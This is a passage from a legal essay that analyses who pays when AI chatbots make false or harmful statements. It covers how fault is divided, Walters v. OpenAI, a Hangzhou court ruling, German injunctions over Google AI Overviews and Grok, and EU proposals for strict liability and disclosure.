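It is harder to measure how much control manufacturers have compared with users, and Charlotin's figures are only limited evidence. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 court filings with hallucinations in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, manufacturers have reduced a problem that three years of sanctions on users had not stopped. But he may still find more cases from the later months,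 and nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI.

In the dose example, a court would first examine the company's conduct, and might find that a careful developer would have made the chatbot take doses from an official source or decline to give them. It would then consider whether the man saw a warning, whether he had the leaflet, and whether an ordinary person should have found the dose strange. Finally, it would compare the two failures and divide the fault. To use invented figures, if his injury cost €200,000 and the court put 70% of the fault on the company and 30% on him, he would receive €140,000.

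The shares would change with the facts. If the man had asked for a scene in a novel in which a character takes the medicine, the company could hardly have expected him to take that dose himself, and the court might put 90% of the fault on him. In many American states he would receive nothing, because they bar claims by people who bear more than half the fault. Elsewhere he would usually receive 10% of his damages. If a pharmacy had offered the chatbot on its website, the pharmacy would probably bear a share too, because it chose the system for medical questions and could have tested the answers against its own information.

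No formula produces these percentages, so two judges could reasonably differ. Dividing the fault changes little for the accountant, because she did nothing wrong and the business owner probably did nothing unlawful. The company would bear the whole loss if she could establish its liability; otherwise she would.

### When one party cannot pay

A court can divide fault by percentage, but a party without money may pay nothing. Suppose a father gives his daughter the wrong dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice. Her injury costs €200,000, and the court puts 60% of the fault on the company and 40% on the father. If each owes only its own share, the daughter loses whatever one of them cannot pay. Under joint liability, she can collect the full amount from either, and whoever pays can then claim back the other's share.

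| Who cannot pay | Each owes only its own share | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| The father | The company pays €120,000 and the daughter goes without €80,000 | The company pays €200,000 |
| The company | The father pays €80,000 and the daughter goes without €120,000 | The father pays €200,000 |

Joint liability thus means that if one wrongdoer cannot pay, the other bears the loss instead of the injured person. It lets the daughter claim everything from the company without suing her father, although the company may then pursue him for his 40%. Courts have also imposed joint liability for invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, a New York judge in 2023 made two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty, as Charlotin records.

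The drawback, as Kowert described, is that a developer with a very small share of the fault may have to pay the full award. A large manufacturer would often be the only party with enough money to pay it, so it would in effect insure its users' mistakes. Many American states therefore limit joint liability, for example to defendants whose share of the fault exceeds a threshold.

### The machine as defendant

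The European Parliament refused AI systems legal personality in 2020. It thought the step unnecessary because harm from an AI system nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with it, and the law can hold that person responsible. Brensing (2026) still argues for legal personhood and is developing a trial with EU limited companies. In July, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presented Delaware's more limited plan. An AI agent would manage the daily business of a company that could own property and be sued in its own name. The company's single owner would have to keep it adequately funded, and would owe its debts only if the owner failed to do so or used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. Such companies could operate only in a supervised 30-month test programme. A draft bill from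 June, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would leave owners liable in damages for their own acts and require them to report adverse events. The plan would partly answer the objection that a machine has nothing to pay with, though injured people could normally collect only what the company owned. It would create a new kind of deployer but would not make an ordinary chatbot liable for its answers, so the accountant would still need a claim against the manufacturer. The plan was still only a proposed law on 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

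## The case for requiring proof that the company was at fault

Unless a legislature introduces a presumption of liability, the accountant will usually have to prove that the manufacturer was careless to win a claim against it. Supporters of this rule want courts to keep it for AI. They argue that every language model makes some errors, so an error alone does not show that anyone did wrong, and that courts can already identify the companies that did under ordinary negligence law.

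### Old law for new machines

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers tend to answer new technology with special rules that soon look foolish. Nineteenth-century American courts, for example, applied the ordinary duty of care to lifts and their builders, but legislatures added detailed statutes anyway. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating a lift that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute, just over two miles per hour. Dickinson expects special laws for AI to age as badly, and the largest technology companies to shape them to their own advantage.

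In his view, defamation law already covers machines. It requires that the defendant published a false statement and was at fault, but not that a human wrote the words. He cites a 1983 Georgia libel case over a telephone directory that misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same reasoning, an AI company would be liable if a defective design led to the false statement, or if it learned of the statement and kept publishing it.

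Dickinson accepts that injured people who cannot prove a wrong would have no claim to compensation, and he considers private insurance a more efficient way to cover their losses. That might work for the man with the medicine, whose health insurer could pay for his treatment, but it is less clear which policy would cover the accountant.

For cases where an AI system's complexity hides the company's carelessness, he points to a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness, the court presumes that the defendant was careless. In the classic case, a barrel fell on a pedestrian outside a flour dealer's window. A federal court in California also allowed a sudden-acceleration case against Toyota to proceed, although the claimant's expert could not identify the exact software bug. So even this defence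 of existing law includes a narrow presumption of fault. The doctrine suits false statements badly, because Kalai and colleagues' proof implies that even a carefully built model will produce some, and an error that careful companies' models also make is weak evidence of carelessness.

Dickinson also mentions a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis to judge an AI system by its results. A system would be reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average for everyone who does the same task, human or AI. In an invented example, people who look up a stranger's past wrongly report a conviction in 2 of every 10,000 searches, chatbots do so in 6, and each group handles half the searches. The average is 4, so a chatbot with a rate of 3 would pass, and its manufacturer would owe the accountant nothing, even if the sentence about her had been easy to prevent.

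OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) argues most fully that errors are unavoidable. The company's expert, Christopher Jules White, wrote that nobody can foresee every error and that a developer cannot check answers for accuracy as the model generates them. He wrote that trying to do so would undercut the benefit of getting new text in seconds. This is one party's evidence, and it establishes less than the company needs, because a manufacturer that cannot prevent all false statements may still be able to prevent many false statements about criminal convictions.

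### *Walters v. OpenAI*

OpenAI submitted that evidence in the first American defamation case over a hallucination to reach judgment. On 3 May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, used ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had just brought against Washington state's attorney general. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had a copy of the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. When he pasted parts of it into ChatGPT, it generated an accurate summary.

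Riehl then began a new conversation and entered only a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents. When he entered the link again, ChatGPT described a case about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. On the next attempt, it named the treasurer as Mark Walters, a nationally known radio host. Walters had never held that post, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

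Riehl had known Walters for more than a decade and testified that he saw at once that the summary was wrong. But according to a footnote in OpenAI's brief, he suspected for a time that it might describe some other lawsuit against Walters. Within about an hour and a half he had established that the summary was false, and he never published it. The next day both men entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the error.

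Walters sued OpenAI, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted the company summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the facts that matter are not in dispute. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out her three grounds, each enough to defeat the claim.

A statement is defamatory in Georgia only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have read the output that way. The output included notices that ChatGPT could not open the link and that its knowledge cutoff predated the lawsuit. OpenAI's terms of use also warned of errors. Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce fiction before, and he did not believe the accusation.

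Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, compared OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who admits that a story may be untrue and tells it anyway. He argued that libel law would be very different if disclaimers were enough to avoid liability. This objection counts against a rule that warnings always protect the company, but the judge relied on much more than warnings. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will continue to give disclaimers the same weight as public trust in AI grows.

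American defamation law requires different degrees of fault depending on whom the statement is about. A private person normally has to prove negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The evidence of actual malice must also be clear and convincing, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. These rules rest on free-speech rulings by the Supreme Court and are newer than the common law that Dickinson wants to preserve. Dickinson himself notes that liability for defamation was historically strict.

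Judge Cason held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and that he had not proved even negligence. In a Georgia defamation case, negligence means using less skill and care than a reasonable publisher would in the defendant's position. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. White testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters did not try to rebut him.

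Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because it knew that ChatGPT invented facts. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every mistaken output however much care it took. Her answer leaves room for a narrower claim that the developer left out a particular safeguard that a careful company would have added.

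To show actual malice, Walters cited OpenAI's own warnings and a remark by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone on Earth. But knowing that a model makes errors is different from knowing that a particular sentence is false, and there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the output before Riehl read it. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) questions how a test of a human's state of mind can apply to a language model. A claimant could look instead at what the company's employees knew, but those employees will almost never have seen the sentence.

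Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him. Courts sometimes presume damage when a statement accuses someone of a crime, but his admission rebutted that presumption. He could not recover punitive damages, partly because he never asked OpenAI for a correction.

AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) welcomes the ruling because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check what they publish. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the lawsuit so weak that little follows from it. He also sees a problem with measuring care by industry practice, because OpenAI is large enough to set the standard that a court then applies to it.

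That problem becomes more serious the more weight courts give to industry custom. The early law on lifts treated custom as relevant but not decisive, so a court could find a builder careless even if all its competitors did the same. OpenAI's brief relied on Georgia authority that the profession largely sets the standard in defamation cases. If courts apply that rule to AI, claimants will find it very hard to show that a whole industry is careless.

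### The invented campus

A Chinese court reached a similar result on different grounds. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that in June 2025 a man used an AI application to look up a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the application repeated that the campus was real. After he supplied proof, it generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

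The court dismissed the claim and announced the result on 29 December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, gives the most detailed account. The promise bound nobody, because an AI system has no legal personality and the company had not used it to make such an offer. The tribunal in the Air Canada case had held the airline responsible for its chatbot's false information, but that chatbot was describing the airline's own fares.

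The court required the claimant to prove fault and actual harm. Chinese law imposes strict liability for defective products, but the court decided that the application was a service. It reasoned that a product has standardised and stable qualities that someone can inspect, while generated text does not. It added that strict liability would burden providers excessively and hinder innovation. Sixth Tone reports two further reasons, that generating such content is not generally a high-risk activity and that developers have limited control over the content.

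The court identified three duties of care.

- Providers must review content for toxic, harmful or illegal material under a strict standard, but they do not have to guarantee that everything else is accurate.
- They must tell users clearly that AI generated the text and that it may be wrong, with conspicuous warnings at the right moment when a professional question affects someone's safety or property.
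- They must use the technical measures that are standard in the industry, so that the service is at least as reliable as the market average. Services for health care, counselling or emotional companionship must meet a higher standard.

The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in prominent places on the screen. It had completed the state's required security filings and assessments for its model, and it produced evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court found that the company was not at fault. It also found no harm, because the false claim about a campus had not affected any decision the man made.

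The ruling is more useful than *Walters* for working out what care requires, because the court named specific duties and said they could change as the technology develops. The man with the medicine might have a case under it if the chatbot gave him a dose without a prominent warning. The accountant would gain less, because all the warnings were for users. A standard set at the market average also raises Goldman's problem again, since a company can meet it while the whole market performs badly.

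The claimant formally had the burden of proof, but the company won partly because of its own records. Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, therefore advises AI providers to keep logs of incidents, complaints and each version of their warnings. Good records help a company even when there is no presumption against it. Without a presumption, however, a company with bad records can keep quiet about them unless the claimant gets a court to order disclosure.

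### Fault after a warning

An injured person may be able to prove what the company knew by reporting the false statement to it. In *Large Libel Models?*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh tentatively argues that an AI company could meet the test for actual malice if it received notice of a particular false statement and refused to act. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he compares the company to a newspaper. A reporter who hears from the subject of a story that an accusation is wrong, and prints it without checking, shows reckless disregard for the truth. In one case, the Supreme Court found that a newspaper could have acted with actual malice when it had access to tapes that might have cleared a man but did not listen to them.

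*Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, raises the objection that courts usually measure fault at the time of publication, so a complaint on Tuesday cannot make Monday's answer reckless. But if the chatbot generates the same accusation for someone else on Friday, the company already knows about the complaint. That notice could make it liable for repetitions if it had a workable way to stop them. No court had decided the point when Quinn Emanuel wrote the guide. The activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Meta had ended in a settlement in August 2025, and his suit against Google was pending.

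Private people may not always need to give notice. According to a Jotwell review of Volokh's article, he suggests that they could also sue over negligent design, much as people sue manufacturers whose badly designed products injure them, but they would have to prove actual injury. This is the narrower claim that *Walters* left open, and the accountant needs it because she cannot report a statement she has never seen.

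*The First Stab Theory*, on the Volokh Conspiracy, describes what Volokh considers perhaps the strongest argument for immunity, that an AI answer is a valuable first attempt at research. The argument fits Riehl, who went on to check the answer, but not the business owner, who didn't check it, and the accountant was harmed as a result.

### Whether Section 230 ends the case early

In the United States, a claimant might lose before a court considers fault. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects website operators from liability for content that somebody else provided. If a customer posts a false review, the victim can sue the customer but generally not the review site. Quinn Emanuel notes that it is still unsettled whether this protection covers text that a model generates. *Walters* does not settle the question, because OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in its request for summary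 judgment.

The argument against immunity is that the model generated the false statement. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) reports that courts distinguish between hosting other people's content and contributing materially to its creation. When a model invents a conviction, the claim appears on no website, so it is difficult to name another person who provided it.

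Henderson and colleagues think the answer depends on how the system works. They compare a basic model with systems that only quote existing pages, systems that retrieve documents before generating an answer, and systems that developers have adjusted with human feedback. A system that only quotes is much like a search engine, and its operator can say the words are somebody else's. That defence weakens as the company does more to shape the output, even though some of that shaping may reduce errors. This is one reason they urge courts and legislators to consider which designs a rule would reward.

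They oppose broad liability for AI speech, as Dickinson does, but they are less confident in existing law. They find many obstacles to holding anyone liable, including the need to prove a state of mind, and warn that these could amount to immunity in practice. They want the law to encourage investment in specific technical measures that make models safer, which a fault rule can do only if some claimants can prove fault.

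The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* proposes stronger protection for providers. A provider would lose immunity only if the user neither asked for the accusation nor supplied it, the provider received notice identifying the exact prompt and output, and the claimant showed concrete harm. The accountant would not meet the notice condition, because the prompt and output are on the business owner's computer.

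### What the accountant would have to prove

As a private person, the accountant would have to prove negligence rather than actual malice. If Section 230 did not block her claim, an American court would expect evidence on four matters.

| What she must prove | Evidence that could prove it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot accused her and someone read it | The saved conversation or the company's log | The business owner and the company |
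| A reasonable reader could take it as fact | The wording, the warnings on the screen and the owner's testimony | The business owner and the company |
| The company was negligent | Test results, earlier complaints, decisions about safeguards, and expert evidence on what careful developers do | The company and independent experts |
| She suffered a loss | The owner's reasons for hiring someone else, and her accounts | The business owner and the accountant |

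The company might even dispute that it published the false statement. OpenAI argued in a footnote to its brief that erroneous software output does not count as publication under Georgia law, but told the judge she need not decide the point.

On meaning, her case is stronger than Walters's, because the business owner had no complaint to compare with the answer, had not known her long, and believed what he read. But the company would point to its warnings and ask how often he had seen the chatbot make mistakes. So her claim could depend on a stranger's experience with chatbots, even though the harm to her would be the same if he had used one every day.

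Negligence would be the hardest part to prove. She would need an expert to identify a safeguard, such as blocking unsourced statements about convictions, and to explain why a careful developer would have used it. After *Walters*, it would not be enough that the company knew its model hallucinated. Proof that a competitor already used the same safeguard would help greatly. She could gather some of this evidence from outside the company by asking several chatbots about private people and comparing how often each invents a crime.

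Those tests could show that the company's model was worse than others, but not why. To learn why, she would need internal documents showing what the company's own tests found about false accusations, whether engineers proposed the safeguard, and why managers rejected it. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Bloomberg Government expects courts to order AI companies to hand over records of training data, filters and complaints, and reports that one federal court has already made a company preserve its users' logs. A memo showing that managers rejected the safeguard because it made the chatbot less popular could win her case. If the company had never tested for false accusations, she would have to persuade the court that a careful company would have.

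Finally, the accountant would need the business owner's testimony to prove her loss, because she had no contract to lose. By contrast, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that is suing Google over a false AI summary, alleges that customers cancelled contracts they had already signed. A court might presume damage because the statement accused the accountant of a crime, and unlike Walters, she would not admit that it did her no harm. But as Quinn Emanuel explains, even a private person may have to prove actual malice to recover presumed damages if the statement concerns a matter of public interest. She would therefore want the court to treat her invented conviction as a private matter.

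## The case for liability without fault

Under a presumption of fault, the accountant would not have to prove that the company was careless, which is the hardest part of her case, but she could still lose. If the company uses its records to persuade the judge that it was careful, she gets nothing, even though the statement about her conviction is false and she lost the work because of it.

Supporters of liability without fault regard such losses as a cost of running a chatbot. If even carefully built models make some false statements, the manufacturer can expect to harm somebody every year, just as a railway can expect accidents. The manufacturer also earns money from the service, while the accountant gained nothing from the answer that harmed her.

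Suppose a chatbot's false accusations would cost 100 people €10,000 each in a year, and reasonable safeguards would prevent 80 of those losses. Under a presumption of fault, a company that proves it used the safeguards owes nothing, and the other 20 people bear €200,000 in losses. Under liability without fault, the company pays the €200,000, which gives it a financial reason to prevent those losses too. The court also does not need to hear experts on what careful developers do.

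### Two recommendations to the EU

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the European Commission's independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, recommended strict liability for some AI systems. The group pointed out that legislators had often imposed it on earlier technologies that were lawful but still caused some harm, such as trains, cars, pipelines and nuclear power. It recommended the rule for technology that operates outside private spaces and can typically cause significant harm, and did not think novelty alone justified it.

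For now, they mainly had in mind vehicles, drones and robots of a certain weight and speed. In one of their examples, a robot carrying heavy parts leaves a factory and hits a passer-by, who should not have to prove that anyone in the factory was careless. A surgical robot that stays in one place would not normally qualify, and a chatbot fits the description even less well. The experts also noted that strict liability typically covers physical harm to people or property but not purely financial loss, such as the accountant's.

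For other technology, the experts proposed lesser changes. Manufacturers would be strictly liable for defects, including those that appeared after release if the manufacturer still controlled updates. Panagopoulou and colleagues repeated this recommendation in 2023. In claims that depended on fault, the court would shift the burden of proof to the company if the victim faced disproportionate difficulty and cost in proving what care the law required and that the company had not taken it. If the company had failed to keep or hand over records it should have logged, the court would presume the fact those records could have proved. For false statements, the experts therefore supported something close to a presumption of fault, although the victim would first have to prove that the technology caused the harm.

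Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the experts for relying mainly on rules of evidence. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, proposed changing the basis of liability itself. He compared four options for the draft AI Liability Directive:

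1. Withdraw it.
2. Keep it as it was.
3. Add a fault-based rule for high-risk AI systems.
4. Turn it into strict liability for high-risk AI systems.

Bertolini preferred the fourth option and considered the third an improvement. He rejected the other two, and thought keeping the draft unchanged would be worse than withdrawing it, because a weak EU law would hinder a better one. The Commission withdrew the draft about three months after the study appeared.

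Under his preferred rule, the single operator that controls the AI system and profits from its use would pay. He took this idea from the Parliament's 2020 draft, but would also accept a rule naming the AI Act's providers and deployers. The operator could escape liability only through *force majeure*, an extraordinary outside event. After paying, it could recover money from other companies that had contributed to the harm. Presumptions and disclosure rules would become largely unnecessary, since nobody would have to find out who had been careless.

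His main reason is that victims should get compensation without long and costly lawsuits. He found no evidence that EU product liability law had made companies invest more in safety, and credited safety regulation and concern for reputation instead. This weakens the argument that strict liability would prevent the last 20 losses. But few people have sued under that law, which requires them to prove a defect, so its record is weak evidence about how a rule without that requirement would work.

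Bertolini's rule for high-risk systems would probably not help the accountant either. The AI Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by product and use, such as recruitment, and a general chatbot usually doesn't qualify. He also opposed a separate, milder regime for all other AI. He argued that the legal definition of AI is so broad that it could include a smart toothbrush, and that such a regime could end up replacing most of the ordinary law of civil wrongs.

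He did see merit in separate rules for particular classes of application, and a legislature could take that approach for chatbots that answer medical questions. An earlier study by the Parliament's research service, from September 2024, came closer to covering chatbots in general. According to the European Parliament, it proposed extending the draft directive to general-purpose AI (systems that can perform many tasks) and discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability.

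### Insurance and harmless uses

The standard objection to strict liability is that companies could not insure against it and that harmless uses of AI would suffer. Insurers traditionally estimate risks from past claims, as the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies noted, but there are few past claims over false statements by AI. Error rates are a poor substitute because an insurer would need to know how many errors cause harm. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) cited an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that Google's AI search summaries were correct 91% of the time with the Gemini 3 model. At Google's scale, the remaining 9% would mean millions of wrong answers an hour, though most of them presumably harm nobody. A model can also repeat one false accusation to thousands of people, so many losses could arrive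 at once.

The experts answered that legislators often cap the damages payable under strict liability and require companies to take out insurance. They accepted that strict liability might make some companies hesitate to promote research, but argued that uncertainty about who must pay discourages them more. A cap makes a company's risk more predictable because victims bear any loss above it. The man with the medicine, for example, might need lifelong care that costs more than the cap.

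Strict liability can burden harmless uses of a chatbot, but only indirectly. The same chatbot that falsely accuses an accountant may also translate menus and write birthday poems. A harmless poem gives nobody a claim, so strict liability costs the company nothing for that use. But if the company sells one subscription for everything, people who only want poems help pay for claims over false accusations, and a small developer that can't afford insurance might withdraw the whole product.

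The objection is therefore stronger against strict liability for every chatbot error than against a narrower rule, such as one limited to bodily injury caused by medical answers. Bertolini similarly argues against identical rules for all AI, since a language model and an industrial robot create very different risks.

### Compensation and orders to stop

Compensation pays for harm that has already happened, while an injunction (a court order to stop) forbids the defendant to repeat the statement. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2026) describes a case in which the difference matters. In 2025 a newspaper illustrator in Sydney drew a picture for a story about a three-year-old girl who had disappeared in 1970. Google's AI summary took the illustrator's name from the credit and presented the illustrator as the alleged murderer. Google quickly corrected the error, so an injunction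 would have achieved little more, and it could not have made up for any harm done before the correction.

The Munich Regional Court explained in its judgment of 28 May in case 26 O 869/26 (LG München I, 2026) that an order to stop does not depend on fault. It is enough that the defendant caused the unlawful interference with someone's rights, or that its conduct gives reason to fear one. Damages usually do require fault. Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, which Bertolini lists among Europe's general liability clauses, applies to a person who intentionally or negligently injures another's protected rights.

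| | Order to stop | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To prevent repetition | To pay for harm already done |
| Fault | Not required | Intent or negligence |
| Other conditions | An unlawful statement and a risk that it will recur | An unlawful statement, a loss and a causal link |
| Consequence for the company | A ban, with a fine payable to the state if it breaks the ban | Payment to the injured person |

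Fault can still matter after a court issues an order, because German courts fine a defendant for breaching it only if the defendant was to blame. News reports that the Munich court held Google "liable" can mislead. The court held Google responsible for the statements and ordered it not to repeat them, but awarded the claimants no damages.

### Google and the two publishers

The claimants were a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary, which mainly produces books and magazines about technology and history. On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for the publishing house's name and *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary that its model generates from web pages. It began with "yes", followed by a claim that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, a list of the scam's supposed features and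 advice on what to do.

According to this Google AI overview and another six days later, the business lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, billed them after phone calls that never took place, and often changed its name to avoid identification. The overviews also linked it to unrelated companies, and the first source cited was a law firm's warning about someone else.

According to a timeline by PPC Land, the publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. Two weeks later Google asked for more information. The disputed text eventually disappeared, and a newer overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

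LG München I treated the AI overview as Google's own statement. Google's AI had evaluated the sources, answered the question in its own words and structure, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google alone chose to offer the system and could influence its algorithms. The court therefore rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information. Had the court accepted it, Google would have had to act only after someone notified it of an obvious violation, which is the rule German courts apply to ordinary search results.

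The judges also considered what Google could reasonably check. A search engine cannot investigate every website it lists, and the internet would be hard to use without search engines. But Google could compare an overview with the few pages it was based on, and people could still find information without overviews. The case also differed from the 2013 ruling on autocomplete, because autocomplete only suggests a question, whereas an overview answers it.

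The court said that one might consider requiring Google to check an overview only after a complaint, but it did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. The judgment is therefore weak support for the view that a company must prevent a false statement before anyone has reported it.

At the hearing, Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a speaker is normally still responsible for a false statement even if further research could prove it wrong. They compared the overview to a headline on a newspaper's front page. Many people read only the headline, so a publisher is responsible for one that makes a complete statement by itself, whatever the article inside adds. The overview was just as complete and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to check every link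 anyway, the overview would be much less useful than Google claimed.

The right to free expression did not protect the overview either. The court classed the remark about dubious business practices as an opinion, because it combined fact with judgment and German law defines opinion broadly. Google could in principle rely on the right to express opinions. But an algorithm had produced this one, it reflected nobody's conviction, and the court saw the service mainly as a business activity. The opinion also rested on false facts, so the publishers' reputation outweighed Google's interest in stating it. The court did, however, refuse to ban a conclusion that readers might have drawn for themselves but that appeared in neither overview.

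The burden of proof decided several of the other claims. Because the accusations could seriously damage a business, Google had to show that they were true. It submitted complaints from review sites, but the court held that reviews by unknown people were not enough. The judges did not think it damaging to say that the publishing house worked with a certain debt-collection company, so the publishers had to show that this claim was false. They lost on that point because they had offered no evidence. These were interim proceedings, in which each side only has to make its facts credible, so a full trial could reach a different result.

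### The appeal and other German rulings

Google told The Decoder on 11 June that it was reviewing the decision, which was not yet final. By 3 July it had said it would appeal, according to UTS. *Germany*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of legal developments, lists the injunction as in force since 28 May. Any appeal is still undecided.

The Hamburg Regional Court had already issued a similar order over Grok, xAI's chatbot, in LG Hamburg (2025). On 6 August 2025, Grok's account replied to a user on the social network X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with the claim that a large share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. The court gave xAI a chance to respond, but the company offered no evidence for the claim.

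In its order of 23 September, the court held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post. Grok described its statements as based on facts, so users were likely to give them particular weight. The company ran the account and had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it there. The order is a weaker precedent than the Munich judgment because its reasoning is only a few short paragraphs long and the court decided without an oral hearing. But it extends the same approach from search summaries to a chatbot.

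Other courts have reached similar positions under different laws. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be responsible for a false overview, but dismissed a claim by plastic surgeons because the overview, read as a whole, was not false. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, describes a May 2026 ruling by the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, which based a comparable duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Bundesgerichtshof. That appeal also matters for the Munich dispute, because the Bundesgerichtshof does not hear appeals about interim injunctions. The main authorities are still interim orders from regional courts, so Vetrugno goes too far in concluding that any company offering a generative system to the public is now responsible for what the system produces.

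### What a presumption of fault would add

A German claimant who can show that a damaging AI statement appeared may be able to stop it without proving fault, and the company will often have to show that the statement was true. A presumption of fault would therefore help only a claimant who also wanted money.

Suppose the two publishers sued Google for lost sales. For losses before they complained on 2 February, they would have to prove that Google had negligently allowed the overview to appear, and the evidence for that is inside the company. They have better evidence for later losses, because a similar overview appeared eight days after they complained. A presumption would therefore help them most with the earlier losses, by making Google prove that it had taken care. If Google proved that, only liability without fault would make it pay for losses in those first two weeks. Under either rule,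 the publishers would still have to show that the overviews had cost them sales.

An order to stop would help the accountant less than it helped the publishers. By the time she learns of the accusation, if she ever does, the business owner will have hired someone else. An order could protect her from losing the next client, provided she could prove what the chatbot had told the business owner. A presumption of fault could help her recover what she had already lost, if she could prove the loss.

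An order to stop would not help the man who has already taken the overdose of medicine. He may be able to prove everything except fault. In Germany, the fowl pest ruling might already require the manufacturer to disprove fault, but only if the courts apply it to chatbots and he first proves that the chatbot was defective.

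## Can an injured person prove fault without a presumption?

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for people like the man who took the overdose, who can prove their injury but cannot see what happened inside the company. The Commission said that the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI systems made such claims difficult or too expensive to bring. Article 3 would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk AI systems. Article 4 would have let courts presume that a company's fault led to the AI system's output, but in most cases the injured person would still have had to prove the fault.

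The draft applied to fault-based claims for damages outside contract. It left each country to define fault and decide which losses to compensate. In principle it covered any victim and any type of damage, so it could have helped with harm to reputation wherever national law compensates it. Member states could also keep rules that favoured claimants more, so Germany could have kept its fowl pest rule, which reverses the burden of proof on fault.

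### Article 3: the company's documents

Article 3 of the draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, would have required a claimant to take several steps.

1. She asks the manufacturer or deployer for evidence about a particular high-risk system that she suspects of causing the damage.
2. If it refuses, she can apply to a court, even before she sues for damages. She must present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
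3. The court orders only the disclosure that is necessary and proportionate, and takes trade secrets into account. It can also order the company to preserve evidence.
4. If she has sued the company and it disobeys the order, the court presumes that it breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The company can still rebut this.

The last step was the draft's only presumption of fault, and it penalized defendants for withholding evidence. A defendant would not have triggered it by refusing the request in the claimant's first letter, or by handing over a complete file that didn't settle whether the defendant was at fault.

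The order also covered only evidence that the company had "at its disposal". A company that had never tested its system for false accusations would have had no test report to withhold. In 2019, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended a stricter rule on missing records, which could have covered that case.

The Commission limited Article 3 to high-risk systems because the AI Act requires companies to document those systems but gives injured people no right to see the documents. It did not want to push the makers of other systems into keeping equally detailed records. That concern is reasonable for a small company with a harmless product, but it is a weaker reason to exempt a large chatbot manufacturer that already has thousands of pages of test results. A court could have ordered the manufacturer to disclose those results without requiring it to write anything new.

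### Article 4: from the company's fault to the AI's output

A claim based on fault involves two causal links: the company's carelessness must have led to the AI's output, and the output must have led to the injury. Article 4 dealt only with the first. A court would have presumed it on three conditions:

- The claimant had proved the company's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
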